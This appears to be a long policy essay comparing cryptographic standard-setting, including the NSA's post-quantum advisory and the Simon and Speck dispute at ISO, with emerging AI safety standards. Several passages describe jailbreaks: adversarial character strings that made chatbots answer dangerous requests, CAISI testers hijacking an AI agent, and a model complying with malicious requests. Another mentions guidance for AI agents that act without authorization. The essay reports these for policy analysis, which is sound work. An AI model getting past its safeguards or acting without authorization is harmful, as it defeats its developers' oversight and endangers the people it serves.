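Firmware gets special attention because many devices check it with a key fixed in the hardware. If attackers can forge signatures for that key, the owner may have to replace the device.

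The NSA also told operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes the NSA's examples, which include DSA and all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet.

Cryptographers disagreed about what this implied. Valsorda (2026) inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. Hurst (2026) was less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA. Schneier later wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though cryptographers also use that word for attacks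 nobody can carry out. The NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

Hurst's objection is good, and the list alone is weak evidence of a new attack. Still, NIST seems to have concluded that its timetable was too slow. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that on December 3, less than six weeks after publishing the final IR 8547, NIST said a more aggressive timetable was coming soon.

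Anyone could read the 2005 attack on SHA-1 and estimate how long it would take to become practical. In December 2026, only the companies, the government and a few people they had briefed could make that kind of estimate. There are good reasons not to publish a working attack before people can replace the algorithm, but outsiders then have to trust the government's judgment of how urgent the replacement is. Soghoian warns that a rushed move could cost far more than a planned one and take important systems offline.

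### How companies and the UK responded

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement supporting faster action, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been briefed and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects this and other reactions.

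Google had already set a target of 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and their critical systems sooner. Companies that control both ends of a connection can move much faster than an agency with old equipment and many suppliers.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was more restrained. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but said it posed no immediate threat. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, quoted by Otto, urged organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up but recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

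### Making the next replacement easier

Each of these moves would have been cheaper if engineers had designed systems so that their algorithms could be replaced. The budget office's instructions to agencies describe what this crypto-agility involves. Programmers can use libraries that accept new algorithms as plug-ins, and name the chosen algorithm in a settings file rather than in the program itself. An administrator can then switch algorithms without waiting for a new release. The systems that create and store keys also have to handle new types of key, which can be much larger. Even the smallest ML-KEM public key is 25 times as long as one for Curve25519.

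Two computers must also agree on an algorithm when they connect. An attacker who interferes with their opening messages may trick them into choosing the weakest one they both support, so the budget office wants administrators to be able to switch off old algorithms completely.

Validation limits this agility in federal systems, where an agency may wait months for approval of a change it could technically make in an afternoon.

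### Could a weak AI safety technique get an end date?

NIST can set a date for retiring an algorithm when a replacement exists, experts can estimate the resources an attack would require, and someone can list the affected products. AI safety techniques mostly don't meet the first two conditions.

In 2023, for example, Andy Zou and colleagues found that adding certain strings of apparently meaningless characters to a dangerous request could make several leading chatbots answer it, even though their developers had trained them to refuse such requests. A regulator could hardly have set an end date for refusal training, because no technique that could replace it had survived years of attack. Removing it would have made the chatbots less safe. Developers could only patch it and add other safeguards, such as filters.

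AI developers also have a much harder time predicting how much effort an attack will take. Walker knew how many calculations a SHA-1 attack needed and roughly how fast computing was getting cheaper. The effort needed to get past a chatbot's safeguards depends on the attacker's skill, and it can drop to almost nothing for everyone else once someone posts a working prompt online. A new mathematical idea can make a forecast in cryptography wrong too, but AI developers rarely have a reliable forecast at all.

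Listing the affected products should be easier for AI than for cryptography. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they can find out which of their models rely on a technique. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can change the safeguards for every user within days, while Worldpay had to deal with thousands of card terminals. Nobody can change the safeguards for every user of a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

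The deprecated stage would also need a different justification. While a bank that keeps an old cipher mostly endangers itself and its customers, a company with weak safeguards on a model that can help people make weapons endangers many others who never agreed to the risk.

NIST's treatment of SHA-1 suggests a more practical approach. NIST first banned SHA-1 for new signatures, where its weakness mattered most, and allowed it elsewhere. A government could similarly set a date after which refusal training alone would no longer count as enough protection for models above a certain capability level. Developers could still use it alongside other safeguards. Federal buyers could write the rule into their contracts before any regulator had the power to impose it.

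## Adoption abroad and national alternatives

AES and the SHA hash functions protect traffic in almost every country, although no treaty requires it. Some governments still keep their own ciphers, and others accept NIST's competitions as evidence but draw different conclusions from them.

### How a US standard spreads

The Internet Engineering Task Force added AES to TLS, the web's security protocol, in June 2002, seven months after NIST published the standard. The current version, TLS 1.3, normally requires software to support AES and SHA-256. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, included AES in their 2005 standard for block ciphers and the SHA family in their standard for hash functions. World Trade Organization rules give these standards some extra weight, because members are supposed to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

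An ISO listing does not bring users by itself. The ISO standard that includes AES also lists South Korea's SEED, China's SM4 and Japan's Camellia. NTT and Mitsubishi published Camellia in 2000 and let anyone use it without royalties. European evaluators recommended it, TLS supported it, and nobody has found a practical attack on it. But no large government outside Japan promoted it, few websites ever chose it, and Firefox later dropped it. AES had the US federal market, and once most computers supported AES, everyone else had a reason to use it too.

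Adoption abroad seems to depend less on foreign designers than on royalties. NIST received AES entries from researchers in 12 countries and chose a Belgian design, which certainly helped, but SHA-2 is used worldwide even though the NSA designed it alone. In the early 2000s, the group that wrote the Wi-Fi security standard dropped OCB, an efficient way of using AES, for a slower method because OCB was patented.

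In 2006, ISO based the first edition of ISO/IEC 19790 on FIPS 140-2, NIST's standard for testing cryptographic products, according to *FIPS 140-3 Adopts ISO/IEC Standards* (Schaffer, 2019). NIST was drafting its own revision at the time but was delayed by the many comments it received. According to the testing laboratory atsec, ISO finally went ahead without waiting for NIST and published a second edition in 2012. NIST adopted that edition in 2019, explaining in the Federal Register (2019) that the technology was now "built, marketed and used globally". Japan and South Korea also test products against the ISO standard.

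NIST gave up some control, because ISO decides when the main text changes. FIPS 140-3 cites the 2012 edition, which ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) replaced in February 2025.

### Simon and Speck

In June 2013, the month of the first Snowden reports, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with very little power or circuitry, such as radio tags. Simon is better suited to hardware and Speck to software. Speck splits each block into two halves. Each round rotates the bits of one half, adds the other half, and mixes in part of the key. It then rotates the second half and combines it with the first. Speck needs no lookup tables, so it is small and fast.

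The US delegation proposed both families to ISO in 2014. NSA officials said they wanted companies that sell to the government to use the ciphers, which was more likely if ISO approved them, as reported by Menn (2017), in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*. The ciphers therefore had the prospect of US government customers, and they were public. But ISO's experts had several objections:

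- Many delegates blamed the NSA for Dual EC, which ISO had also approved. The Israeli delegate, Orr Dunkelman, told Menn, "I don't trust the designers."
- The NSA had published neither a security analysis nor its reasons for the design, which Kölbl (2015) called a departure from common practice.
- Some versions encrypted blocks of 64 bits or fewer, the same weakness that exposed Triple DES.
- ISO already had two lightweight ciphers, PRESENT and CLEFIA, as ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* points out. Even Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive side, questioned whether anyone needed more.

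The NSA's designers finally explained their design in *Notes on the design and analysis of SIMON and SPECK* (Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues, 2017). They wrote that every version kept a security margin of more than 25% of its rounds, comparable to AES-128's three rounds out of ten. Critics checked this against the paper's figures for Simon with 128-bit blocks and keys, which has 68 rounds. The designers said that the best single statistical pattern became useless after 37 rounds, but that many patterns combined might extend this by up to 50%, to 55.5. Adding one round at each end gives 57.5, which leaves a margin of only 15%.

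The designers then changed the 50% figure to 25%, which brought the margin back to 29%, and said that critics had mistaken a very cautious upper bound for an estimate. That may be true, but they never published the analysis behind either number. Nobody had broken the full ciphers, as a British delegate who supported them pointed out. The dispute was about whether other countries should accept the margin on the NSA's word.

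The NSA's handling of the project made this harder. Two of the designers were also the project's editors, so they decided how to answer objections to their own work. At a meeting in Berlin in October 2017, they refused to say whether the agency knew of attacks that academics had not found. *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* is the fullest account of the meetings. Ashur and Luykx, the cryptographers who wrote it, took part and are very critical of the NSA, but the votes of the national bodies are on record.

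| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favor | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% | The NSA dropped all versions with blocks smaller than 128 bits |
| August 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% | The proposal passed two-thirds, but experts thought serious objections remained |
| February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% | The experts moved to cancel the project |

In April 2018, eight of the 16 countries at a meeting in Wuhan voted to cancel the ISO proposal to standardize the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers, four voted to continue and four abstained. The NSA replied in its *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* that a solid majority had supported the ciphers in every ballot and that more than 70 papers backed their security. It also attested that it was "not aware of any cryptanalytic technique" that would let anyone exploit them. The NSA said that approval effectively required 75% support.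 A proposal can pass ISO's committee stage with two-thirds support, but at the next stage no more than a quarter of the votes may be negative, so this one would probably have failed there.

The ban was only partial. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that in November 2018, ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio tags. A different committee had handled those standards. But Google, which had planned to use Speck on cheap Android phones, dropped it that year after protests, and the Linux developers removed it from their kernel.

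NIST meanwhile held an open competition for the same kind of cipher. It received 57 entries and in 2023 chose Ascon, designed by a mostly Austrian team. It published the standard in August 2025. Simon and Speck lacked foreign designers, full explanations and a trusted sponsor, so their failure can't show which of these gaps mattered most. Still, DES and SHA-2 had spread even though the NSA helped design them and didn't explain some of its choices. After Dual EC, many foreign experts would no longer accept design choices without an explanation.

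### China

China has its own version of almost every NIST cryptographic standard. *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026), from the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards, a Chinese standards body, lists the current algorithms and their status.

| Algorithm | Purpose | Chinese national standard | First ISO/IEC listing |
|---|---|---|---|
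| SM2 | Elliptic-curve signatures and encryption | 2016 | 2018 |
| SM3 | Hashing | 2016 | 2018 |
| SM4 | Ordinary encryption | 2016 | 2021 |
| SM9 | Encryption and signatures that use a person's name or address as the public key | 2020 | 2018 |
| ZUC | Encrypting mobile phone traffic | 2016 | 2020 |

Chinese law calls cryptography for anything other than state secrets "commercial". Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, must protect their systems with commercial cryptography and have it assessed every year. They face fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan (about $14,000 to $139,000), according to ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). On November 20, 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a draft that would turn these duties into detailed technical requirements.

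Industrial policy was an obvious motive from the start. In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use a domestic security standard, WAPI. WAPI's cipher, now called SM4, was secret then, so foreign manufacturers could get it only by working with selected Chinese companies. China suspended the deadline for compliance after the US objected, and ISO rejected WAPI in 2006. China also had a large market, but that was not enough to get other countries to accept a secret cipher. SM4 entered an ISO standard in 2021, after cryptographers around the world had been able to study it.

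For post-quantum cryptography, China has copied much of NIST's method. The institute announced an international call in February 2025 and accepted public-key and hash designs from October 2025 to the end of April 2026, with two more months for updates. It also plans a call for block ciphers. It promises public review and a report after each round, and encourages foreign designers to take part. But in the Chinese text of its presentation, the institute reserves the right to modify the winning algorithms, while the English text beside it omits this condition. NIST caused an uproar when it proposed modifying the winner of its SHA-3 competition.

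China's case is partly technical. Wang Xiaoyun, who led the 2005 attack on SHA-1, told Reuters in March 2026 that standards based on algebraic, or structured, lattices suffer "some degree of security degradation". Chinese cryptographers have concentrated on unstructured designs such as S-Cloud+, and Wang expected national standards within about three years (Chen 2026, *China likely to have standards for post-quantum cryptography in 3 years*). Anthropic's lattice results eight months later made the preference for unstructured designs look wiser.

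Chinese cryptographers still engage with NIST's work. According to Wang's *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo*, a design called LAC, from a team mostly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reached the second round of NIST's competition. *SM4th and uBlockith* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Chinese company Ant Group rebuilt FAEST, one of nine signature schemes still in NIST's newer contest, around SM4 and another Chinese cipher.

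### Russia and South Korea

Russia's standards, known as GOST, go back to a 1989 Soviet cipher that the government kept secret until the 1990s. A 2015 standard retained that cipher and added a newer one, Kuznyechik. Legally recognized "qualified" electronic signatures require tools certified by the security service, the FSB, which in practice means GOST algorithms. Russia probably keeps its own standards mainly because it distrusts foreign cryptography. It was still developing post-quantum replacements in 2025.

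Russia has also had trouble over unexplained design choices. Kuznyechik and the Russian hash function Streebog, which ISO listed in 2018, share a lookup table that the designers said they had picked from random candidates. In 2019 Léo Perrin, a cryptographer at the French institute Inria, showed that the table has an algebraic structure that would almost never arise by chance. Nobody has turned this into an attack, but the designers' explanation was probably false, so foreigners have good reason to avoid both algorithms when they have alternatives.

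South Korea is a US ally with no obvious reason to fear NIST's standards, but it has supported domestic ciphers since the 1990s, and its government long required agencies to buy validated products that used them. Its post-quantum competition began in 2021 and accepted 16 candidates. In January 2025 the organizers chose two signature schemes, HAETAE and AIMer, and two key-agreement schemes, SMAUG-T and NTRU+. The government plans to move a broad range of industries to post-quantum cryptography by 2035, and pilot projects in areas such as energy and health care run until 2028.

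Korea's competition looks mainly like industrial policy and a way to keep expertise at home. It adds less technical variety than might be expected from the number of winners, because all of them except AIMer rely on structured lattices. A general advance in attacking such lattices could weaken Korean and American standards at the same time.

### Germany and France

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, has recommended FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece since 2020, before NIST had finished choosing its post-quantum algorithms. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, also supports FrodoKEM as a conservative option. Both agencies also accept ML-KEM and recommend hybrids for most users. Their advice does not bind ordinary companies, but it influences which products the agencies approve for government use. EU members agreed in 2025 on a timetable under which they should start moving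 to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2026 and protect their highest-risk systems by the end of 2030.

European support for FrodoKEM is the clearest case of disagreement with NIST on technical grounds. FrodoKEM is not a German or French national design, and its team included several Microsoft researchers. The Europeans had the same public evidence as NIST but cared more about avoiding structured lattices and less about key size. ISO has been preparing a standard that includes FrodoKEM, Classic McEliece and ML-KEM. NIST's open competition made it easier for other governments to disagree with NIST without starting from scratch.

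### Who could write an international AI safety standard?

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. The American one is NIST's CAISI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups in which these institutes could help write standards. One is the EU and the ten countries, including the US, the UK, Germany, Japan and South Korea, that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI.

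| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

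The ratings are Fort's own judgments, but ISO's handling of Simon and Speck supports the low marks for its speed and expertise. ISO took three and a half years to reject the two ciphers, and 26 of the 49 national bodies abstained in the first ballot. Many of them had nobody who could evaluate a cipher, and probably even fewer national bodies could evaluate a frontier model. Fort suggests that safety institutes could advise their national delegations, which would also make it harder for companies to dominate the delegations.

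Fort expects the Seoul signatories to work quickly because they are "fairly like-minded". That may be too optimistic if the US brings a finished draft, since Germany and Japan, both signatories, opposed Simon and Speck. Fort also suggests that the group could later submit its standards to ISO, as the US did with its rules for testing cryptographic products. That route gained worldwide participation, but NIST adopted ISO's text seven years after it came out, and AI models would change many times in that time.

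A US-written AI standard would also lack the network effect that helped spread AES. Each new user of AES gave others a reason to adopt it, but a developer in Seoul gains much less when one in California uses the same safety test. Foreign developers might still comply to gain market access, and a good free test would save other governments work, but neither incentive would create the same pressure to settle on one standard.

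Secrecy would be a bigger problem. A safety institute may need to hide its test questions so that developers can't train models on them, and tests for weapons knowledge may be classified. Foreign governments would then have to trust results they could not check, much as the NSA asked them to trust Simon's security margin. One answer is to publish the method and scoring rules and let each country's institute write its own secret questions. If the institutes got very different results for the same model, they would know something was wrong with the method or the questions.

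Other governments can't let China set its own AI standards, as they can with ciphers, because a dangerous model released under a lax Chinese or American standard could harm people anywhere. But an agreement on safety thresholds would require China and the United States to trust each other's tests. Incident plans, Fort's example, would require less, because the two governments could agree on what to report and whom to call without revealing how their models work.

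## How AI standards are made now

ISO and the IEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017. Fort rated this committee high for legitimacy but low for speed and expertise. ANSI, the private American standards organization, runs its secretariat, and about 40 countries can vote, including the United States and China. Each country's standards body picks its own experts. ISO doesn't pay them, so technology companies and consultancies employ many of them.

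A small group of these experts drafts a text and settles comments one by one, mostly by discussion. The national bodies then vote on the text in stages, under the same rules that applied to Simon and Speck. ISO usually allows about three years for the whole process.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the company, not the model

The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which it published in December 2023 after roughly three years of drafting. It covers how an organization manages AI. To be certified, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, choose safeguards, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. It must also justify leaving out any of the 38 safeguards listed in an annex. An outside auditor checks all this and returns every year for the three years the certificate is valid.

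Under the standard, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and its managers approve whatever risk remains. The standard doesn't limit how often a model may fail or how much it may help someone build a weapon. Amazon's cloud business obtained a certificate in 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. Customers can infer that both companies have a process for managing risk, but not that their models are safer than an uncertified rival's.

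An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, unlike a cryptographic certificate, stays valid when the company replaces its models. This avoids the long waits that slowed post-quantum cryptography, but the certificate therefore gives little information about any particular model.

SC 42 has also written some documents on measurement. One from 2022 explains how to calculate and report error rates for systems that sort things into categories, but it sets no maximum rate.

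### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act gives consensus standards a much bigger role. The Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, and leaves the technical details to European standards bodies. Once the European Commission accepts a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the requirements the standard covers.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline. In October 2025 its draft on quality management became the first under the request to reach public comment. That month CEN and CENELEC agreed that delayed drafts could skip the final vote if they did well enough at the comment stage. In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, due to apply from August 2026, to as late as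 December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One of its main reasons was that the standards weren't ready.

JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO's work. The Commission's research center had pointed out that ISO's AI standards mostly address risks to an organization's objectives, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee therefore had to write new texts on questions where engineers have no special authority, such as how much bias is acceptable.

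For the most capable general-purpose models, the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice instead of waiting for JTC 21. Companies, academics and campaigners commented on successive drafts, and the experts finished in July 2025, after about ten months. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. This process resembles NIST's more than ISO's, because a public authority chose the authors and participants did not vote on the text. But the code leaves developers to define their own levels of unacceptable risk.

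### Rules that companies write for themselves

Frontier developers also have their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one each. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add if a model has those capabilities.

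Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share research and recommend common practices, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Only companies that develop frontier models can join, so the Forum would not meet OMB's first condition for a consensus body, that any interested party can take part.

A company can update its framework in weeks, but can relax it just as quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to announce any such change. A California law passed later that year still lets the largest developers choose their thresholds, but requires them to publish a framework, follow it, and explain how it takes account of national, international and industry standards.

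### NIST's guidance and "zero drafts"

NIST's main text is the AI Risk Management Framework, which it published in January 2023 after 18 months of work. The framework has four parts. Organizations *govern* by assigning responsibility and keeping records, *map* the risks a system might create, *measure* those risks, and *manage* them. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment". The framework is voluntary. In the fall of 2026, it was still on NIST's renamed AI web page, *Super intelligence* (2017).

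NIST also writes what it calls zero drafts, early texts that it hands to private standards bodies to finish. After asking for suggestions, NIST chose two topics, AI testing and the documentation of models and datasets. In 2025 it invited comments on an outline of the testing draft, which it wants to fit with ISO/IEC standards. A good draft could save a committee a lot of time and give NIST influence over the result, but NIST loses control of the text once it hands it over. ISO's members have reason to read such drafts carefully, since the United States once supplied the text that brought Dual EC into an ISO standard, though NIST is at least developing these drafts in public.

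Several other pieces of guidance are, or recently were, open for comment:

| Subject of the guidance | Draft | Comments due |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the misuse of models (AI 800-1) | Second draft, January 2025 | March 15, 2025 |
| Testing models with benchmarks (AI 800-2) | First draft, early 2026 | March 31, 2026 |
| Attacks on AI systems, and defenses (SP 2400-102) | First draft of new edition, November 9, 2026 | December 18, 2026 |
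| Measuring how much AI helps people (SP 2400-801) | First draft, November 24, 2026 | February 22, 2027 |

The U.S. AI Safety Institute posted the first of these drafts on its *Guidelines* (2024) page before it became CAISI. NIST (2026) describes the draft on attacks as a common vocabulary that can "inform other standards". When NIST announced the benchmark draft, it acknowledged that consistent practices for evaluating AI were "only beginning to emerge".

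NIST's newest draft, SP 2400-801, concerns uplift. Researchers usually measure uplift by giving a randomly chosen group access to an AI model and comparing its results with those of a group that has only ordinary tools. If 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a model and 20 of 100 complete it without one, the measured uplift is 10 percentage points. With groups this small, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22 points. Guidance on group sizes and methods could make such studies much easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

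The two November drafts are Special Publications, so a future law or purchasing rule could make them binding, as has often happened in cryptography.

NIST often gathers opinions before it writes guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting in May, with more than 400 participants, on AI failures and attacks. In October the agency issued ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents act without authorization during training or testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers monitoring the agents, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before a restart and notifying the government. It lists the NSA as a co-author, which the published standards that contained Dual EC never did.

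### CAISI's agreements with developers

In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their models before and after release. Microsoft signed one in 2026. These agreements give the government access to models that no standards committee can examine.

CAISI used this access in 2025 to find two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a customer's behalf. By combining the flaws with a known technique for manipulating AI agents, its testers could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI can also test models whose developers have no agreement with it. In September 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American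 models it tested.

That comparison was useful, but CAISI is not neutral. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for it, including spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. Two of the five concern security, but none mentions safety by name. NIST did not have to promote American ciphers when it chose AES, and it selected a Belgian design. A foreign government would have good reason to check CAISI's results itself before relying on them.

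CAISI also works with private test makers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale AI, which published the test, supplies data and tests to AI developers. Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. That stake is a reason for outsiders to examine DualChem's questions and scoring, though it does not make DualChem a bad test.

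The White House's testing framework is harder to examine. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalized the voluntary framework in August 2026 without publishing it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to produce key documents. The framework therefore lacks the main safeguard of NIST's cryptographic competitions, which is that experts can look for weaknesses.

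Government institutes have also begun to write guidance together. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, announces the first best-practice document from a network of nine countries and the EU. The network includes the United States but not China.

### Testing on data the models have not seen

In July 2026, a different part of NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE. AITE keeps its test data private, so developers can't train their models on it. An organization gives NIST a suitable dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs them all on the same data, scores them the same way and publishes the results with estimates of uncertainty. It promises to protect the data and models as controlled unclassified information, the government's category for sensitive material that isn't classified.

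The program is still very small. It started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually (NIST, 2026). The first tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*. None of them tests whether a model is dangerous, and NIST warns that a model may perform differently on new data and tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to take part.

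But NIST has made this approach work before. It has tested face recognition software since 2000, using photographs that the developers can't see. In 2018, the best program failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a large database, down from 4% in 2014. Buyers could use these figures even though NIST set no pass mark. However, the testers know who is in each photograph, and many safety tests lack such known correct answers.

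### Choi's "un-standards"

Choi calls NIST's recent frameworks "un-standards" because they do not make anyone's practice more uniform. The AI framework follows the pattern of NIST's popular Cybersecurity Framework, under which an organization should fix each newly discovered software flaw or record it as an accepted risk. The detailed rules behind this provision call for repairs within "organization-defined response times". A company that takes a day and one that takes a year can both say they follow the framework, as long as each defined its response time accordingly.

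In Choi's view, this makes the frameworks useless as a legal test of reasonable care. They give organizations a shared vocabulary, but most adopters only need to document what they already do. NIST has not shown that the AI framework improves results, and it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness for later.

Choi's preferred explanation for such texts is that presidents keep giving NIST tasks it knows it can't complete, and a flexible framework lets it respond quickly without pretending that experts agree. Choi finds two other explanations less convincing. One is that NIST is holding back so that a young technology can develop, but it has studied software standards for more than fifty years. The other is that NIST is following the federal preference for consensus standards, but the law lets it write its own where none exist.

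Other agencies have had similar trouble. The Food and Drug Administration must approve software in medical devices, a much narrower field than all software. It drafted a general policy in 1987, never finalized it, and withdrew it in 2005. This suggests that a frontier AI standard could be hard to write even though it would apply to only a few companies.

Choi is less convincing in playing down industry's influence. By Choi's own account, Microsoft led the work on NIST's framework for secure software development "to head off more rigid alternatives". A text can be vague because experts have not agreed or because companies applied pressure, and it is hard to tell which from the text alone. Choi also concedes that shared test data, benchmarks and measurement tools would offer "real promise of meaningful standardization". AITE is an early attempt to provide some of these.

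### The case for consensus

Companies that build frontier models know things about them that outsiders don't, and they are more likely to share this knowledge in a process they help control. Even the framework Microsoft shaped drew on the company's decades of experience securing its own products, and Choi reports that many commentators consider the framework promising.

A flexible standard can also outlast changes in technology. The Defense Department did the opposite with Ada, a programming language it developed and required its programmers to use. Many projects ignored the requirement, and after about fifteen years Ada accounted for only 2% of the software market. The department dropped the requirement in 1997. A government that prescribed one AI safety technique today could easily make the same mistake.

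Rules about process can work, too. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a management standard for occupational safety, and found that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. This is the best evidence that a standard like ISO/IEC 42001 might do some good without numerical limits. But workplace injuries are common enough for managers to count them and learn from them, and a company can't learn to prevent an AI catastrophe that way.

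Consensus standards are also easier to use across borders. World Trade Organization rules favor international standards, and a company can use the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in South Korea and Brazil. China would probably not accept a standard from an American agency that is tracking its progress in AI, but both China and the United States vote in SC 42.

### The case against it

The companies that must comply with AI standards have too much say in writing them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the membership of JTC 21 in early 2025 and found that just over half the members it identified worked for companies or consultancies, while fewer than a tenth came from civil society. The group isn't neutral, and a head count doesn't prove that companies got the text they wanted. But the imbalance matters because the members decide questions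 about people's rights as well as engineering.

Consensus is also slow. The worst consequence is in Europe, where a law that depends on a committee's work may have to wait for it. Direct standard-setting isn't necessarily fast either, as NIST's post-quantum competition showed. Even the three years NIST once estimated for writing a standard alone would span several generations of frontier models.

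Finally, consensus texts tend to be vague. Committee members can more easily agree that a company should assess its risks than agree on a limit that one of them would fail. ISO/IEC 42001 fits this pattern. NIST's AI framework also leaves out limits, but the need for consensus doesn't explain why, because NIST wrote the framework and could have included them over a company's objections. Giving a government agency the final say would therefore remove one obstacle to a measurable safety standard, but the agency would still need a limit it could defend.

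## Can frontier AI safety be specified as precisely as cryptographic security?

An agency that wanted to set a safety limit for AI models would first need an exact definition of failure. Cryptographers have had one for encryption since 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed judging a scheme by whether an attacker can win a guessing game. Researchers have begun to write similar games for AI. Several parts of the cryptographic approach carry over, but for most dangerous behavior there is no agreed way to decide whether the attacker has won.

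### The encryption game

For public-key encryption, the game works like this:

1. The defender generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, such as "sell" and "hold".
3. The defender flips a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. The attacker's advantage is the probability of winning minus one half, so an attacker who wins 75% of games has an advantage of 0.25. A scheme is secure if no attacker with a stated amount of computing power has an advantage above some tiny number, such as 2^-40 (about one in a trillion).

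The simplest form of RSA fails this demanding test because it always encrypts the same message in the same way. The attacker can encrypt both "sell" and "hold" with the public key and see which result matches the encrypted message. Secure schemes therefore add fresh randomness each time, which is why the sender in the earlier lattice example added up a random selection of equations.

A standard can use every part of this game. The scheme is a fixed, published procedure. The attacker may try any strategy within the computing budget, so the designer doesn't have to list attacks in advance. The result is a number, and the winner is clear because the guess either matches the coin or doesn't.

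The game also lets cryptographers prove, by what they call a reduction, that breaking a scheme would solve a well-studied mathematical problem. Suppose an attacker wins 60% of games against a full-size version of the lattice scheme. If the right-hand sides of the published equations were replaced with random numbers, the sum that the sender transmits would be practically random too, so it would hide the message and the attacker would win only 50%. Anyone with a set of equations could therefore run the attacker against them a few hundred times and tell from the win rate whether they contain a secret. Mathematicians have looked for an efficient way to do that for two decades without finding one, which is good evidence that no such attacker exists.

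AES has no proof of this kind, only its long record of surviving attacks. Proofs do show that common ways of using AES on long messages are secure if AES itself is.

### The same game for an AI model

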